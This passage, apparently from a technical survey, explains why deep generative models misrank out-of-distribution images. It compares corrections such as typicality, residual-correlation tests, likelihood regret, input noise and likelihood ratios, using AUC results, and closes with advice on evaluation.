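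Schirrmeister and colleagues also found a case in which a worse fit gave a better ranking. They replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which are biased towards local patterns, with fully connected ones. This change raised the negative log-likelihood on clothing images from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but it also raised the AUC for distinguishing them from handwritten digits from 0.15 to 0.81.

For developers without a broad image collection, they suggest using only the part of Glow's score that comes from the last of its three stages, which mainly describes overall shape. That part alone had an AUC of 0.929 for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers and 0.600 for separating it from CIFAR-100.

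### Distance from the average log-likelihood

Other corrections use no background model. The typicality score of Nalisnick and colleagues is the distance between an input's log-likelihood and the model's average,

|log q(x) − average log-likelihood|,

where q is the model and a large distance marks the input as foreign. An image 2,000 nats above the average is then as suspicious as one 2,000 nats below it.

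The typicality score detects foreign inputs better than the raw score when their likelihoods are higher than those of normal inputs, and worse when they are lower. Suppose both groups' log-likelihoods follow bell curves with the same spread. If the foreign group's mean is one standard deviation above the normal group's, switching from the raw score to the typicality score raises the AUC from 0.24 to 0.64. If it is one standard deviation below, the switch lowers the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64.

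Batches are easier to test than single images because averaging reduces the spread. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of 10. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute these successes to typicality. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high rank of house numbers to estimation error and interpret typicality scores as a correction for it. On their account, the model overrates simple images, and a rule that flags very high scores happens to catch them. A sufficiently accurate model then wouldn't need the correction, which would only discard information, whereas even a perfect model would need it if typicality is the cause.

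The evidence doesn't settle whether estimation error causes the failure. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got the same failure on house numbers, with an AUC of 0.02. Ranking images by their distance from the median score raised the AUC to 0.76. They take this as reason to doubt that deep models are at fault. However, a single Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so its failure is equally compatible with estimation error. The WAIC ensemble's perfect result on house numbers had supported the estimation-error account, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the ensemble's reported performance.

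### Testing what the model fails to predict

Wang and colleagues propose a test on residuals instead. Subtracting an autoregressive model's prediction from each pixel value and dividing by the usual size of the error leaves a sequence of residuals. If the model's predictions are right on average, the residuals of familiar images are uncorrelated. The score is

d · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²),

where d is the number of values and ρ_l is the estimated correlation between residuals l positions apart. A high score suggests that the image has structure the model did not expect. For images, they count only separations of whole rows, since the others mostly add noise.

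With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.16 to 0.83 for house numbers and from 0.88 to 0.97 for celebrity faces. A simple linear predictor reached 0.95 on house numbers, but its AUC on faces fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual comparison sets differ mostly in texture. A high AUC on them therefore doesn't show that a score can detect unfamiliar objects.

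The residual test and the typicality test miss different anomalies. Wang and colleagues describe residuals that repeat every two positions and have exactly the expected overall size. A typicality test on these residuals does not flag them, but the residual test detects the repetition because it measures correlations. When the model predicts an image perfectly, the residuals and their correlations are all zero. The residual test then gives the image the most normal score possible, but the typicality test would flag it.

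### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed their score for variational autoencoders. It takes three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary lower bound on the log-likelihood of x.
2. Keep the rest of the model fixed and adjust the encoder for this one input until the bound stops improving.
3. Subtract the original bound from the improved one.

Likelihood regret is the increase in an image's estimated log-likelihood when the encoder is adjusted to fit that image alone. It should be small for familiar inputs, because training has already fitted the encoder to similar ones. The AUC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.193 to 0.875, and for clothing from digits it rose from 0.201 to 0.988. Random noise stayed easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.994. The adjustment takes less than 0.3 seconds per image. It has to be confined to the encoder, because the rest of the network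 can adapt to any single image, familiar or not. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the whole network, the AUC for house numbers was 0.195.

Likelihood regret scores an example by part of the gap between the bound and the exact log-likelihood, which is an error to remove when you rank by density. The score works only because the encoder does worse on unfamiliar inputs. If the encoder were optimal for every input, the regret would be zero everywhere and couldn't rank anything.

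### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues argue that most detection methods measure the wrong thing. A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different one. To show this, they fitted Gaussians to an image classifier's features for ImageNet, then worsened the fit by making the covariances more spherical. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

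Training on examples of foreign inputs works only for foreign inputs that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional class for everything else. It correctly classified bottles and cans as foreign, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. A likelihood ratio has the same weakness if its background comes from too narrow a sample.

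*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* adds noise to the input instead of correcting the score. The noise raises the low entropy of simple foreign images. When noise was added only to house numbers, a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale was enough to bring the AUC close to 1. In real use nobody knows which images are foreign, so the method compares each image with the training images, using features from a pretrained classifier. The less similar an image is to its closest match, the more noise the method adds before the flow scores it.

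The AUC was above 0.92 on all ten pairs of datasets, but the flow seems to contribute little. Ranking images by similarity, without any density model, did about as well or slightly better. Giving the flow pure noise scaled by the similarity, instead of the image, also did about as well.

The researchers tried to show that the flow contributes separately by replacing the similarities with random numbers that had an AUC of 0.76. With house numbers as the training source and CIFAR-10 as the foreign one, the flow raised the AUC to 0.82. This is weak evidence for the correction, because the flow's raw log-likelihood already reaches 0.997 on that pair.

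Another approach uses more than one number from the model. A probabilistic circuit is a density model built from sums and products, so it can compute exact probabilities for parts of an input as well as for the whole. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collect the probabilities from many points in the circuit, average them over a batch, and compare the averages with their expected values under the model.

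On five tables, the test detected 72% of foreign batches of 10 rows, compared with 28% for the overall log-likelihood, with both set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. For single rows, the test detected only 4%, which is no better than chance and worse than the log-likelihood's 9%. The method of Bhumika K and colleagues can therefore reveal a change in a stream of payments but can't rank individual ones. It is also sensitive to errors in the model. With full-size images of handwritten digits, it raised false alarms on 82% of batches of 1,000 genuine test images because it detected the model's small misfits.

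### What a correction costs

Every correction relies on an assumption about the unwanted inputs. Compressed length works only if a general compressor describes them relatively well, and typicality works only if their log-likelihoods are unusually high or low. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result shows that no score works against every foreign source. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* tests older corrections with one kind of flow, and the table shows some of its AUCs, which give a sense of how much these assumptions limit the corrections.

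| Training source | Foreign images | Raw score | Compressed length | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 |

All three corrections fix the well-known failure in the first row, but each makes at least one other row worse. The likelihood ratio almost completely reverses the raw density's nearly perfect ranking of digits above clothing. This can happen because the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that the ratio is optimal only if the background is the true distribution of the foreign inputs.

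### Checking the corrected score

A corrected score needs the same checks as a raw one, and some of them become more important. The raw score and the correction have to refer to the same data. For example, a compressor works on integer pixels, so its code lengths can be compared with a discrete model's probabilities but not with a continuous density at the raw integers.

Random errors can also matter more after a background score is subtracted. The subtraction removes much of the spread between examples, while the errors of the two separately trained models add up unless they are shared. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1,240 nats, independent errors of 50 nats put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order. If the subtraction reduces the spread to 100 nats, errors of the same size misorder 15%. Retraining both models with new seeds and comparing the rankings shows how serious the problem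 is.

The rule of keeping one comparison set unused applies here too. Ren and colleagues followed it by choosing the amount of damage using foreign data other than the test set. They used letters when the test set was handwritten digits, and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 when the test set was bacteria discovered later. The rule also applies to scores without adjustable settings. Researchers developed many of these corrections because house numbers had ranked too high, so success on house numbers is expected. A bank could choose its correction using card fraud from one year and then test it on a different kind of fraud from the next. Reporting the raw score's AUC alongside the corrected one would show whether the correction has made anything worse.
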